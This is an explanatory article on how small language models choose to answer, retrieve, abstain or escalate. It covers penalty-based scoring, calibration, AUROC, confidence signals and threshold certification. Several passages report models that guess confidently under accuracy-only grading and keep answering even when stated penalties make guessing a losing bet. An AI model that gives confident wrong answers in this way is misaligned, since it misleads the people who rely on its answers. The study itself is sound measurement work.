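# Judging small language models on when they answer, retrieve, abstain or escalate

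## The four decisions and how to score them

A small language model is a text-generating model with few enough parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets) to run on a phone, a laptop or a single graphics card. There is no agreed size limit. *Punching Above Their Weight* (2026) cites definitions that go up to roughly 30 billion parameters and reserves "tiny" for models below 3 billion. Vaithinathan Aravindan and Kejriwal (2026), in *Second Guess*, set the limit at 10 billion. That limit is sensible because the weights of a 10-billion model take up about 5 gigabytes at four bits per parameter, and many laptops have that much free memory. Research on when such models should answer sometimes includes models of up to 14 billion parameters.

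The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) gives three reasons to run a small model locally instead of calling a much stronger one over a network: the prompt never leaves the device, there is no network delay, and the model works without a connection. However, logging, weak disk security and telemetry can expose what a local model reads, even if no prompt ever goes to a cloud provider (*Sub-Billion, Super-Frontier*, 2026). Running locally also avoids cloud fees. *Less Is More* (2026), which describes building a small model into a mobile word game, puts the April 2026 price of flagship cloud models at $4.50 to $30 per million output tokens (a token is a word or piece of a word). Three hints per puzzle for 100,000 daily players would cost hundreds of dollars a day, while the same hints generated on the players' phones carry no fee per query.

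Small size hurts some abilities much more than others. Developers can tune a small model for a narrow task such as extracting relations from text. In *Sub-Billion, Super-Frontier*, a half-billion-parameter model scores 0.828 on that task, and the best 3-billion model scores 0.844. Factual recall suffers more, because a model has to store the facts. OpenAI's *Introducing SimpleQA* (2024) presents a test of short factual questions and reports that the company's smaller models get fewer right, probably because they have less world knowledge. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) gives SimpleQA results for two open-weight models without web access. The 120-billion model got 16.8% right and 78.2% wrong, and the 20-billion model got 6.7% right and 91.4% wrong. The 20-billion model is still twice the size limit for a small model, and there is little reason to expect a typical 4-billion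 model to know more.

The 20-billion-parameter model attempted 98% of the questions and got about 7% right and 90% wrong. On the same test, gpt-5-thinking-nano, the smallest of the reasoning models in OpenAI's *GPT-5* system card (2025), got 11% right and 31% wrong, and declined the rest. Neither model has much knowledge, and almost all of the gap in their error rates comes from how often they decline to answer.

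Sources differ on whether small models are well placed to make this choice, but their claims are compatible. OpenAI's explainer *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) argues that a small model can find it easier to recognize its limits. For example, a model that knows no Māori can decline a question in Māori, whereas a model that knows some has to estimate how likely its answer is to be right. Vaithinathan Aravindan and Kejriwal report from the experimental literature that calibration, the agreement between a model's stated probabilities and how often it is right, generally improves with scale, and that smaller models are more overconfident. OpenAI's claim is about how much computation good self-assessment requires in principle, while Vaithinathan Aravindan and Kejriwal describe how existing small models behave.

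### The four actions

A small model, or the software around it, can respond to a question in four ways. It can answer from what it learned in training. It can retrieve documents and read them before answering. It can abstain, for instance by replying "I don't know". Or it can escalate the question to a larger model or a person, which many papers call deferring. The rule that picks one of the four for each question is the decision policy. The model can learn this rule in training, or a developer can add it outside the model with a few lines of code that compare a confidence number with a cut-off.

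*Know Your Limits*, a survey by Wen, Yao and colleagues (2025), defines abstention as refusing to answer a query and allows for partial cases, such as a reply that declines and then guesses anyway. A system may abstain because the query is defective, because the model is likely to be wrong, or because an answer would violate human values. This section covers defective queries but leaves out refusals based on values, such as declining to help with a dangerous request, because they have little to do with the chance of being right. A question that rests on a false premise is defective, and no model of any size can answer it. Wen and colleagues warn that a confidence score captures this kind of problem poorly.

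A model can also ask the user what they meant. Asking resembles retrieving because both use resources to gather information, and the model must still decide afterwards whether to answer, abstain or escalate. Any of those three decisions ends the small model's part in the task.

### Two models and a hundred questions

Suppose two models are given the same 100 questions. Model A answers all of them and gets 60 right. Model B answers 70, gets 55 right and says "I don't know" to the other 30. Which is better?

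Suppose A and B are the same model with two different policies, so they give identical answers whenever both answer. Then, of the 30 questions that B skipped, A got 5 right and 25 wrong. A and B have the same answer quality, meaning how often the model's answers are correct, because they share a model. They differ in decision quality, meaning how well the chosen actions suit the chance of being right and how good or bad each outcome is. Ranking two policies on decision quality therefore requires specifying how good or bad each outcome is.

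Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, use a scoring rule that makes the cost explicit with a single number *t* between 0 and 1:

- a correct answer scores 1 − *t*
- a wrong answer scores −*t*
- an abstention scores 0

At *t* = 0, errors carry no penalty. At *t* = 0.75, an error subtracts three times as much as a correct answer adds. Model A scores 60(1 − *t*) − 40*t* = 60 − 100*t*, and Model B scores 55(1 − *t*) − 15*t* = 55 − 70*t*.

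| Policy | Right | Wrong | Abstained | *t* = 0 | *t* = 1/6 | *t* = 0.5 | *t* = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 60 | 40 | 0 | 60 | 43.3 | 10 | −15 |
| Model B | 55 | 15 | 30 | 55 | 43.3 | 20 | 2.5 |
| Perfect choice | 60 | 0 | 40 | 60 | 50 | 30 | 15 |
| Always abstain | 0 | 0 | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A scores higher when errors carry no penalty, but B scores higher at *t* = 0.75, where A does worse than a system that never answers. They tie at *t* = 1/6 because the policies differ only on the 30 questions that B skipped, and A is right on 5 of those, or one in six.

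The "perfect choice" row shows the result of withholding exactly the 40 wrong answers from the same set. This is out of reach in practice, but it shows how much a better policy could add without new knowledge. At *t* = 0.75, B falls 12.5 points short of it. B is still not cautious enough for these stakes, since 11.25 of those points come from the 15 wrong answers it gave and only 1.25 from the 5 right answers it withheld.

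The general rule follows in one step. Let *p* be the probability that the model's answer to a particular question is right. The expected score from answering is

*p*(1 − *t*) + (1 − *p*)(−*t*) = *p* − *t*.

Abstaining scores 0, so the model should answer only when *p* is greater than *t*. Here *t* is both the penalty for an error and the confidence threshold for answering. Terven and colleagues point out that the rule supplies only an incentive and doesn't guarantee that the model has a decent estimate of *p*.

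The idea is much older than language models. Terven and colleagues trace it to C. K. Chow's 1970 paper *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff*, which dealt with machines that sort patterns into classes. Chow gave these machines a reject option, which lets them decline to classify a pattern when the probability of its most likely class is below a threshold. Raising the threshold lowers the error rate but increases the number of rejects, so the best threshold depends on how bad an error is relative to a reject. The problem above is the same, with answers in place of classes and "I don't know" in place of rejects.

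*Honesty over Accuracy* (Mohamadi, Wang and Li, 2025) uses the same rule in another form, scoring a correct answer 1, an abstention 0 and an error −λ, which puts the threshold for answering at λ/(1 + λ). The threshold is 75% for a penalty of 3 and about 99% for a penalty of 100. At any fixed threshold, this scale and the earlier one rank policies identically, since one is a multiple of the other, but the rankings can differ when scores are averaged over several thresholds. An error at *t* = 0.9 loses 0.9 points on the earlier scale and 9 on this one, so high-stakes results dominate the average on this scale.

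Metrics defined without *t* usually still imply a value for it. Plain accuracy has *t* = 0. Vaithinathan Aravindan and Kejriwal report "composite risk", the share of questions where the model either gives a wrong answer or abstains from one that it had originally got right. For model B that is (15 + 5)/100, or 20%, against 40% for A. The measure penalises errors and needless abstentions equally, so the expected penalty is 1 − *p* for answering and *p* for abstaining, and the break-even point is *p* = 0.5. That threshold may suit a trivia game, but it would probably be too low for a system that answers questions about drug doses.

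### Adding retrieval and escalation

With four actions, it is easier to count penalties than points. A correct answer has a penalty of 0 and a wrong one has a penalty of 1. Abstaining then has a penalty of 1 − *t*, because the penalties are the scores above with their signs reversed and a constant added. Suppose that the penalty for abstaining on a question is 0.30, so *t* = 0.70, and that the small model has a 40% chance of being wrong. The other figures in this table are also invented, but plausible.

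| Action | Fee | Chance of a wrong answer | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer directly | 0 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Retrieve, then answer | 0.05 | 0.22 | 0.27 |
| Escalate | 0.12 | 0.10 | 0.22 |
| Abstain | 0.30 | none | 0.30 |

Escalating has the lowest expected penalty. If the device loses its connection and can't reach a larger model, the best choice becomes retrieving from documents stored on the device, with an expected penalty of 0.27. If those documents are also poor, and the model would still be wrong 32% of the time after reading them, the penalty for retrieving rises to 0.37 and the model should abstain. The right action changes twice even though the small model, the question and the 60% chance of a correct answer stay the same, so no policy based only on the model's confidence can get all three cases right.

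The threshold for answering from memory also changes, and it should rise when the model has better alternatives. If the model can only answer or abstain, it should answer when it is more than 70% likely to be right. The threshold rises to 73% if it can also retrieve at a total cost of 0.27, and to 78% when the larger model is available.

*Knowing When to Ask for Help* (2026) derives the same threshold from a formula for a junior model that works through a task in steps and can hand it to a senior model. Let *q* be the senior model's chance of being right, γ the cost of calling it, and *L* the loss from an error. At the last step, the junior model should escalate if its own chance of being right is below *q* − γ/*L*. With the numbers from the table, this threshold is 0.90 − 0.12/1 = 0.78. At earlier steps, the formula adds the cost of the remaining work to the threshold, so a junior model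 facing a long and expensive job should escalate sooner.

The score should penalize escalation because it undermines the reasons for running a model locally. Escalating uses the connection, may cost money per token, and sends the prompt to someone else's computer. For a user who installed a local model to keep medical notes private, the penalty might be 0.5 instead of 0.12, and then even an excellent large model is not worth calling. A benchmark that scores final answers without penalizing requests for help would give top marks to a small model that escalates every question and answers none itself.

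The table makes retrieval look worse than it is because it assumes the model always answers afterwards, when the model can read the documents before deciding. Suppose the search finds something relevant in 80 cases out of 100, and the model then errs 5% of the time. In the other 20, it finds nothing useful and the model errs 90% of the time. The overall error rate is 0.04 + 0.18 = 0.22, the figure in the table. But a model that can tell the two situations apart should abstain in the 20 bad cases, at a penalty of 0.30 each. With the 0.05 penalty for retrieving included, the total falls from 0.27 to 0.05 + 0.04 + 0.06 = 0.15. Abstaining when the search fails therefore removes nearly half the penalty and makes retrieval better than escalation.

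The same arithmetic covers clarifying questions. *CATWAY* (2026) sets penalties for a robot that can execute a command, ask about it or refuse it. The penalty is 5 for executing an ambiguous command, 1 for asking about a clear one (mostly because it tries the user's patience) and 0 for asking about an ambiguous one. If the command must be either clear or ambiguous, executing it has an expected penalty of 5 times the chance that it is ambiguous, and asking has an expected penalty equal to the chance that it is clear. The robot should execute the command only when it is more than 5/6 sure that the command is clear.

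*Act or Escalate?* (DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju, 2026) tested whether language models weigh costs in this way by default. It used records of human decisions in five areas, including loan approval and content moderation, and inferred a threshold from each model's choices between acting and escalating. These implicit thresholds varied widely between models, and neither architecture nor size predicted them. A developer who swaps one small model for another of the same size may therefore get a quite different threshold for escalating, and accuracy figures would not show the change.

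### Why ordinary grading rewards guessing

Most benchmarks give 1 for a correct answer and 0 for anything else, including "I don't know". Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) prove in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that abstaining is never the best response under this grading, whatever the test-taker believes about the answer. At least one possible answer has some chance of being right, so giving it has an expected score above zero, while abstaining scores exactly zero. In an example from OpenAI's explainer, a model that has no information about someone's birthday and guesses "September 10" has a 1 in 365 chance of a point. Over 365 such people, it gets about one point and gives about 364 wrong answers, yet it ranks above a model that answered "I don't know" every time.

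Kalai and colleagues looked at ten influential benchmarks to see how common this is. Nine give no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, has a language model grade replies on a ten-point scale, and its instructions suggest that an admission of ignorance could score lower than a fair reply containing factual errors. They argue that because developers use such scores to choose models and training methods, they end up choosing models that guess.

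The theorem is beyond dispute, but the claim that leaderboards affect how finished models behave rests on a plausible inference about what developers do. Mohamadi and colleagues add some support from a controlled setting, where a 1.7-billion-parameter model trained on logic puzzles hardly ever abstained when training had no penalty for errors, but often abstained when the penalty was moderate.

The best-known illustration compares two "mini" models from OpenAI on SimpleQA. The explainer gives these figures, and the accuracy and error rates match those in the GPT-5 system card:

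| Model | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5-thinking-mini | 22% | 26% | 52% |
| o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 1% |

By accuracy, the older o4-mini is slightly ahead. It also makes almost three times as many errors. Under the scoring rule above, per 100 questions, gpt-5-thinking-mini gets 22 − 48*t* and o4-mini gets 24 − 99*t*, so o4-mini leads only while *t* is below about 0.04. Anyone who thinks that a wrong answer is even a twentieth as bad as a right answer is good should prefer the newer model. But the newer model's record is no triumph of judgement either. It was right on 46% of the questions it chose to answer, and at *t* = 0.5 its score is −2, a little worse than saying nothing all day. (OpenAI has not published the size of either model. "Mini" is relative to the company's other products, and both may be well above 10 billion parameters.)

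In a later version of the work, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Nature, 2026), Kalai, Nachum and colleagues ran GPT-5-mini and o4-mini on SimpleQA again. Accuracy was lower this time, at 16.0% for GPT-5-mini and 20.6% for o4-mini, with error rates of 20.8% and 76.8%. The researchers then told both models that only correct answers would earn credit and that they should make their best guess. GPT-5-mini almost stopped abstaining and reached 21.8%, against 20.2% for o4-mini, so it knew slightly more despite its lower accuracy on the ordinary test.

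From those figures, GPT-5-mini seems to have abstained mostly on questions it would have got wrong. When instructed to guess, it answered about 62 more questions in every 100 and got about 6 more right, a success rate near 9%, compared with 43% on the questions it answered without that instruction. The 9% is only an estimate, because the instruction may have changed its replies in other ways.

Kalai and colleagues want benchmarks to state the scoring rule with each question, telling the model to answer only if it is more than *t* confident because a mistake loses *t*/(1 − *t*) points. Their 2025 paper gives the penalty at *t* = 0.75 as 2, but the formula gives 3, as does the Nature version. They base their case partly on an experiment in which four large models answered every question twice and abstained if the two answers disagreed. This cut GPT-5's accuracy from 0.49 to 0.42, so a developer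 looking at a leaderboard that ranks by accuracy would reject the method. With a penalty of 1 for errors, the same change raised the score from 0.05 to 0.28. When the prompt stated the scoring rule, double-checking helped all four models at every penalty the researchers tried, including zero, where the second answer was used to pick the better guess.

The evidence conflicts on whether models act on a stated penalty. In the Nature experiment, the four large models abstained more as the stated threshold rose, with one exception. Mohamadi and colleagues tested 11 frontier models with stated penalties of up to 100 points on school mathematics, medical questions and graduate-level science, and found that the models typically abstained less than 1% of the time while getting more than 10% wrong. With a 10% error rate and a penalty of 100, the expected score is about −9 per question, whereas always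 abstaining would score 0. The tasks differ, and models may detect gaps in their knowledge of a minor historical figure more easily than errors in a chain of reasoning. Even the four models in the Nature experiment abstained too little, and all scored below zero at penalties of 3 and 9. None of the models in either study is small, and it would be rash to assume that smaller ones follow such instructions better.

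Kalai and colleagues acknowledge a fair objection to printing the rule, which is that users hardly ever state a threshold. In ordinary use, the model or whoever deploys it has to judge how bad an error would be, and that varies by question. A made-up load limit for a lift could kill someone, which is far worse than the nuisance of a made-up acronym expansion. A single *t* for a whole benchmark ignores this variation, but it is still much better than silently assuming that *t* is zero.

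### Four measurements

A score at a given *t* shows how well a policy did overall, but not why. Four other numbers help explain the result.

Coverage is the share of questions that the model answers itself, which is 70% for model B. Selective risk is the share of those answers that are wrong, which for B is 15 out of 70, or 21%. The two need to be read together because a model can lower its risk by answering only the easiest question. (If it answers nothing, its selective risk is undefined.) Terven and colleagues show how the two combine into the average score per question: coverage × (1 − selective risk − *t*). For B at *t* = 0.75, that is 0.70 × (0.786 − 0.75) = 0.025, or the 2.5 points per hundred in the table. A policy therefore scores better than answering nothing only if its accuracy on the questions it answers is above *t*. If that accuracy is below *t*, higher coverage lowers the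 score further.

The other two numbers describe the confidence signal, which is any number taken from a model or its outputs that is supposed to track whether an answer is right. Calibration error measures how far the model's stated probabilities are from how often its answers are right. Suppose a model states 80% confidence on 50 answers, of which 35 are right, and 60% on another 50, of which 30 are right. The first group is off by 10 percentage points and the second by nothing, so the average error is 5 points, or 0.05. Kalai and colleagues caution against treating calibration error as a measure of hallucination. A model that answers every question wrongly and states 0% confidence each time has a calibration error of zero.

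AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures discrimination, or how well the signal ranks right answers above wrong ones. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen right answer gets a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. For example, if three right answers have confidences of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.6, and two wrong ones have 0.8 and 0.5, the right answer has the higher confidence in four of the six possible right-wrong pairs, so the AUROC is 0.67. Random ranking gives 0.5 on average, and a perfect ranking gives 1.

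A signal can have excellent calibration but useless discrimination, or the reverse. If model A attached a confidence of 60% to each of its 100 answers, its calibration would be perfect but its AUROC would be 0.5, and any threshold would make it answer either everything or nothing. Conversely, halving every confidence in the five-answer example leaves the AUROC at 0.67 but pushes all five answers below a threshold of 0.5. Good discrimination makes selective answering possible. If the signal is also well calibrated, a developer can set the threshold at *t* and expect it to work. Some papers instead report the Brier score, which combines the two properties by averaging the squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome (1 for right, 0 for wrong).

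Even a signal that does well on both counts helps only if the policy uses it. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) tests this on hard question sets, with models that stated a confidence and chose whether to answer under a known penalty. As the penalty rose, the models kept answering even when their stated confidence was too low to justify it, and their average scores went negative. An outside rule that applied the correct threshold to the same stated confidences did significantly better, with no change to the models or their answers.

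## Reading a small model's confidence and setting a threshold

A rule that applies a threshold from outside the model needs a confidence number to work with. There are five common ways to get one:

| Signal | How to get it | Access needed | Extra computation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | Ask for a percentage along with the answer | Text only | A few tokens |
| Token probability or entropy | Read the probabilities behind the words of the answer | Token probabilities | Almost none |
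| P(True) | Ask the model whether its answer is right and read the probability of "yes" | Token probabilities | One short extra prompt |
| P(IK), for "I know" | Train a predictor that sees only the question | Model weights | Training, then less than one answer |
| Stability | Ask again in another way and see whether the answer changes | Text only | One or more further answers |

Developers running an open model on their own machine can usually get token probabilities, because software such as llama.cpp can report them. Access is more of a problem when the model sits behind an interface that returns only text. Whatever confidence signal developers use, they also need some questions with known answers to find out how high the score must be before an answer is worth giving.

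### Stated confidence

In *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models*, Shen (2026) asked eleven models to answer multiple-choice questions with a letter and a confidence from 0 to 100. The models came from the Qwen2.5, Llama 3 and Gemma 3 families and had 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. The questions came from ARC-Challenge, a set of grade-school science questions, and TruthfulQA, whose wrong options repeat popular misconceptions. Shen set aside 200 questions from each benchmark for calibration and tested the models on the remaining 1,271 from ARC-Challenge and 617 from TruthfulQA. Shen generated all 25,168 predictions on one MacBook Air.

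Stated confidence barely changed with model size. The median was between 80% and 100% for every model on both benchmarks, while accuracy on ARC-Challenge rose from 33.7% for the smallest Qwen model to 91.8% for the largest. Calibration error fell from 0.497 to 0.023 over the same range, mainly because accuracy rose towards the already high stated confidence.

Discrimination was poor, with AUROC ranging from 0.468 to 0.655 and close to 0.5 for models below 2 billion parameters. High accuracy didn't guarantee a useful signal. Gemma 3 12B got 89.2% of ARC-Challenge right, but its AUROC was 0.509, so its stated confidence was almost no help in finding its wrong answers. Llama 3.2 1B, one of the smallest models, often failed to give a usable number. It followed the requested format in 27.7% of its replies, and a more forgiving parser recovered a confidence from 71.6%.

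Cacioli (2026), in *Verbal Confidence Saturation in 3–9B Open-Weight Instruction-Tuned LLMs*, found much the same with seven models and 524 trivia questions. On average, the models gave 91.7% of their answers a confidence of at least 95%, and AUROC ranged from 0.53 to 0.68. Two models never stated a confidence below 50%. Replacing the percentage with ten verbal classes, from "No chance" to "Almost certain", reduced accuracy to below 5% in five of the seven models.

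Cacioli used one minimal prompt to ask for confidence as a percentage, and a more elaborate prompt might do better. The models clearly have some relevant information, since questions that more of them got wrong also received lower average confidence (a correlation of 0.50). But when Shen reworded the prompt for three models, AUROC stayed between 0.54 and 0.58.

Shen also found that the right option came first in all 817 questions of TruthfulQA's single-answer multiple-choice form, so a program that always answered "A" would score 100%. Shen shuffled the options before running any model, which cut that program's score to 24.8%.

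The fault matters because small models often favour a particular letter. *Bits or permutations?* (Khan, L and Misri, 2026) gave models each question several times, with the options reordered so that the right answer appeared equally often in every position. A heavily compressed Qwen3-0.6B chose "A" 78% of the time and was right 35% of the time. On the unshuffled TruthfulQA, a model could score around 78% through that habit alone. Anyone comparing accuracy or confidence on this benchmark should check the order of the options first.

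### Token probability and entropy

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token. In a multiple-choice test, the probability of the chosen letter can serve as the confidence signal. For longer answers, developers usually average the log-probabilities of the tokens. Entropy measures how spread out the probabilities are:

*H* = −Σ *p* log₂ *p*

It is 0 bits when one token has all the probability and 2 bits when four letters are equally likely.

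These signals usually do better than stated confidence. Khan and colleagues measured an AUROC of 0.69 for Qwen3-0.6B and 0.78 for Qwen3-1.7B from letter probabilities on 1,200 questions per model. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (Cacioli, 2026) reports an AUROC of 0.701 for first-token entropy and 0.554 for stated confidence on free-text trivia answers from Gemma 3 4B. *Confident or Seek Stronger* (Chuang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) compares eight signals on eight models of 1 to 8 billion parameters. Perplexity, which is based on average log-probability, was consistently among the best three, along with two kinds of hidden-state probe (a classifier trained on the model's internal activations). Stated confidence was consistently poor.

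When a model answers in free text, it can word the same claim in many ways, and each wording gets only part of the probability. A low probability may therefore reflect the choice of wording rather than doubt about the facts.

*Can Small Language Models Know What They Don't Know?* (Mudgal, 2026) argues that token entropy is useless below 3 billion parameters, but the result from Khan and colleagues, with far more questions and models of similar size, is the better guide. In Mudgal's tests, entropy was under 0.01 bits in 32 of 35 combinations of models and datasets, for right and wrong answers alike. Each combination had only 20 to 50 questions, however, and one of the paper's examples is hard to reconcile with the measurement. Qwen2.5-0.5B answered "D" with an entropy of 0.000 bits, which means that "D" had practically all the probability. Nearly every sample should then have been "D", but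 five samples from the same model gave D, A, B, D and C. The entropy and the samples therefore probably came from different distributions.

### The model's verdict and its forecast

P(True) comes from a 2022 paper by Kadavath and colleagues. The model first answers the question, then sees its answer in a new prompt that asks whether it is correct. The signal is

P(True) = *p*(yes) / (*p*(yes) + *p*(no)).

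If "yes" has a probability of 0.6 and "no" 0.2, P(True) is 0.6 / (0.6 + 0.2) = 0.75. The second prompt takes little compute because it needs only one token of output. Models asked to state their confidence tend to print the same high percentage every time, and reading the probability avoids this. *Dissecting Training-Free Uncertainty Estimation in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) covers twelve models that take images as well as text. In their readable stated confidences, 80.7% were the maximum value. The average AUROC was 0.60 for stated confidence and 0.71 for P(True).

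*Also Smaller Models Can Reasonably Self-Evaluate Their Confidence* (Kapikiran, Decker and Runkler, 2026) tests P(True) on three models with 3, about 4 and 9 billion parameters. Their AUROC ranged from 0.57 to 0.73 across three question sets. GPT-4.1, a far more capable model, scored 0.62 to 0.71, and the open 120-billion-parameter gpt-oss model was at chance. Kapikiran and colleagues conclude that a model can judge its answers reasonably well even when it knows little.

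Two models with equal AUROC rank their right answers above their wrong ones equally well, but they may not be equally useful. A confidence signal with an AUROC of 0.65 can make a decent model safer, but it can't make a very weak one reliable. Suppose the signal passes half of a model's right answers and a fifth of its wrong ones, which gives that AUROC. If the model is 60% accurate, then out of 100 answers the signal passes 30 right and 8 wrong, so 79% of what the user sees is right. If the model is only 20% accurate, the signal passes 10 right and 16 wrong, so only 38% is right. The 3-billion-parameter model was close to this second case on medical exam questions, with an accuracy of 20.2% and an AUROC of 0.65 for P(True).

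Kapikiran and colleagues also tried eight signals based on four sampled answers per question. Adding "none of the above" to the candidate answers, and treating its probability as a sign of doubt, improved AUROC in 11 of 12 comparisons for the largest and smallest models. One version reached an AUROC of 0.74 for the 3-billion-parameter model on the medical questions. No method was best in every case, so a developer has to test several on the actual model and task.

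P(IK) is a model's prediction, made before it answers, of the probability that it knows the answer. Kadavath and colleagues showed that models can learn to make this prediction, as *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know II?* (2026) recounts. *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors* (2026) estimates P(IK) for each question by sampling 20 answers and taking the share that match the known answer, so 13 matches give a label of 0.65. Labelling 2,000 training questions this way would mean generating and grading 40,000 answers. Once trained, the predictor needs to read only the question, so the system can retrieve or escalate without first generating an answer it won't use.

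A model's forecast of whether it will answer a question correctly seems to reflect how hard the question is for language models in general, rather than knowledge specific to that model. In *Generalized Correctness Models* (2025), Qwen2.5-72B and a weaker Llama model learned to predict which questions each of them would get right, without seeing any answers. Each predicted the other's success about as well as its own. A developer may therefore be able to get these forecasts from a model other than the one answering.

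### Stability and Second Guess

The remaining approach is to ask the model the same question several times. If it has learned the answer, it should repeat it; otherwise, its answers may vary. Semantic entropy measures this variation by grouping sampled answers with the same meaning and computing the entropy across the groups. Samples of D, A, B, D and C form four groups with an entropy of 1.92 bits, while five identical answers have an entropy of zero.

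Sampling a model repeatedly can't catch a mistake that it makes every time. Mudgal found that Gemma 3 1B kept giving the same wrong answers, so its semantic entropy stayed near zero. Cacioli's AUROC of 0.999 for ten samples from Gemma 3 4B is misleading because the score counts how many of the ten are right, which requires an answer key. A score based on agreement among the samples would be highest even if all ten gave the same wrong answer.

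Changing the order of the options in a multiple-choice question is a good way to expose guessing. Khan and colleagues averaged each model's probabilities over four orders and counted how many of the four separate answers matched the averaged one. This agreement had an AUROC of 0.70 for the 0.6-billion-parameter model and 0.80 for the 1.7-billion one, slightly above the letter probability from a single order. Averaging helped calibration more, cutting the error from 0.182 to 0.032 for the smaller model and from 0.240 to 0.084 for the larger. The extra computation also raised accuracy by 5.3 and 3.8 points, respectively.

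Second Guess, the method of Vaithinathan Aravindan and Kejriwal, needs only two prompts and no token probabilities. The first prompt gives four options, and the second adds "I don't know" at a random position. The system gives the model's answer if the model picks it both times, and abstains otherwise.

The evaluation covered four models of 2 to 8 billion parameters on four multiple-choice benchmarks. Average composite risk, which counts wrong answers and needlessly withheld right ones equally, fell from 40.25% to 29.44%. Across the 16 model-benchmark pairs, the method withheld 322 wrong answers and 149 right ones. The models rarely chose "I don't know". The method withheld 301 of the wrong answers because the model switched to another ordinary option, and 21 because it chose "I don't know".

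Second Guess withheld 471 answers, of which 32% were right, so withholding them improves the score only if the threshold *t* is above 0.32. It let through 1,129 answers, of which 71% were right, so if *t* is above 0.71, withholding every answer would score better. The method therefore suits moderate stakes, where *t* is between those values, and has no setting that would make it more cautious.

The gains were largest where the model was weakest. Composite risk fell from 68% to 42% for Llama 3.1 8B on SuperGPQA, a set of graduate-level questions, but stayed at 14% for Qwen3 4B on CommonsenseQA. Each combination had only 100 questions, so a single answer moves its result by one point and the differences between individual models mean little. The average across all 1,600 results is more reliable, with a margin of error of about 2.6 points either way if the results are treated as independent.

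The comparison with other methods appears to contain an error that understates Second Guess's advantage. The closest competitor was self-evaluation, where the model abstains if it rejects its own answer, and its reported improvement was 7.69 points. But the composite risk given for self-evaluation equals its error rate in every case, as if it had never withheld a right answer. On CommonsenseQA, self-evaluation cut Llama's right answers from 80 to 58. Counting such losses reduces its average improvement to about 2 points. The closest competitor is then an entropy threshold combined with the "I don't know" option, at 5.56 points.

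It is less clear why Second Guess works. Inserting "I don't know" at a random position changes the letters and positions of the other options, and small models are sensitive to both. Some of the switching may come from this reshuffling alone, in which case any harmless fifth option would work as well as "I don't know". Vaithinathan Aravindan and Kejriwal did not test such an option.

### What recalibration can repair

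If a model is right only 60% of the time when its stated confidence is 95%, a developer can use labelled questions to fit a formula that converts stated confidence into an estimate of accuracy. The formula can't improve the ranking of answers by confidence if it is strictly monotone, meaning that a higher stated confidence always converts to a higher estimate.

The proof in Shen is short. Suppose the formula turns 95% into 60% and 90% into 45%. A threshold of 92% on the old scale and one of 50% on the new scale let through exactly the same answers. Every threshold on one scale has such a partner on the other, so the possible combinations of coverage and selective risk are identical. AUROC depends only on the order of the answers, so it doesn't change either. (The argument applies to one formula used for everything. Fitting a separate formula for each task can improve the ranking of the pooled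 answers, because it moves all the answers from one task up or down relative to the other.)

Temperature scaling is a popular formula of this kind. It converts a confidence *c* to log-odds, ln(*c*/(1 − *c*)), divides by a positive constant *T* and converts back. A large *T* pulls confidence towards 50%. With *T* = 10, for example, 95% becomes 57%. But log-odds are positive for any confidence above 50%, and dividing by *T* keeps them positive, so no *T* can bring a confidence that starts above 50% below it.

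This means temperature scaling can't calibrate a model that always states more than 50% confidence and is right less than half the time. Its average converted confidence can't fall below 50%, so its calibration error is at least 50% minus its accuracy. Qwen2.5-0.5B got 22.4% of TruthfulQA right, so its error had to be at least 0.276, and the best temperature left it at 0.283. In 8 of the 22 combinations of model and benchmark, the fitted temperature reached the top of the allowed range for this reason.

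Platt scaling multiplies the log-odds by a constant *a* and adds a constant *b*. A negative *b* can push every confidence below 50%. With *a* = 1 and *b* = −4.2, a stated 95% becomes 22%. For Gemma 3 1B on ARC-Challenge, the calibration error was 0.687 before correction, 0.262 after temperature scaling and 0.030 after Platt scaling. Platt scaling reduced the error in 21 of the 22 combinations, all except Qwen2.5-14B on ARC-Challenge, which was already well calibrated.

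The corrected Gemma model is still not useful for selective answering. Its accuracy is 25.5%, and its AUROC is 0.516, so its confidence barely separates right answers from wrong ones. After correction, that confidence is roughly 25% on nearly every question. This matches its accuracy, but a sensible threshold would stop it from answering at all.

Shen also tried isotonic regression, which fits a rising step function instead of a smooth curve. Its calibration error was similar, but it merged an average of 20.2 distinct confidence levels into 5.3, which leaves fewer thresholds to choose from.

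### Thresholds that fail on a new task

A threshold that works on one set of questions can fail badly on another. Shen chose thresholds that kept the error rate on ARC-Challenge within 20% and applied them to TruthfulQA. All five models exceeded that limit, by 1.3 to 30.6 percentage points. Llama 3.1 8B answered 95.9% of the questions and got about half of those answers wrong.

Recalibrating on each task helped some models. Gemma 3 12B went from 12.6 points over the limit to 0.9, but then answered only 34.8% of the questions. Llama 3.1 8B stayed about 30 points over because its confidence hardly separated right answers from wrong ones on TruthfulQA, which rescaling could not change. Gemma 3 4B ended up with a threshold so high that it answered nothing.

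Sharing a correction between models doesn't work either. Among the combinations of model and task where temperature scaling was feasible, the average calibration error was 0.157 with a single temperature for everything, 0.155 with one for each task, and 0.072 with one for each combination. A developer therefore needs labelled questions from the intended task, answered by the model that users will run.

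### A guarantee from a small sample

Even with the right questions, a low error rate on a small sample could be luck. Shen's certificate can rule that out to a chosen degree of confidence.

In the simplest case, the developer fixes one threshold in advance and every answer above it is right. If the true risk were 10%, the chance of *n* right answers in a row would be 0.9ⁿ, which falls below 5% at *n* = 29. So 29 answers without an error are enough to say, with 95% confidence, that the risk is below 10%.

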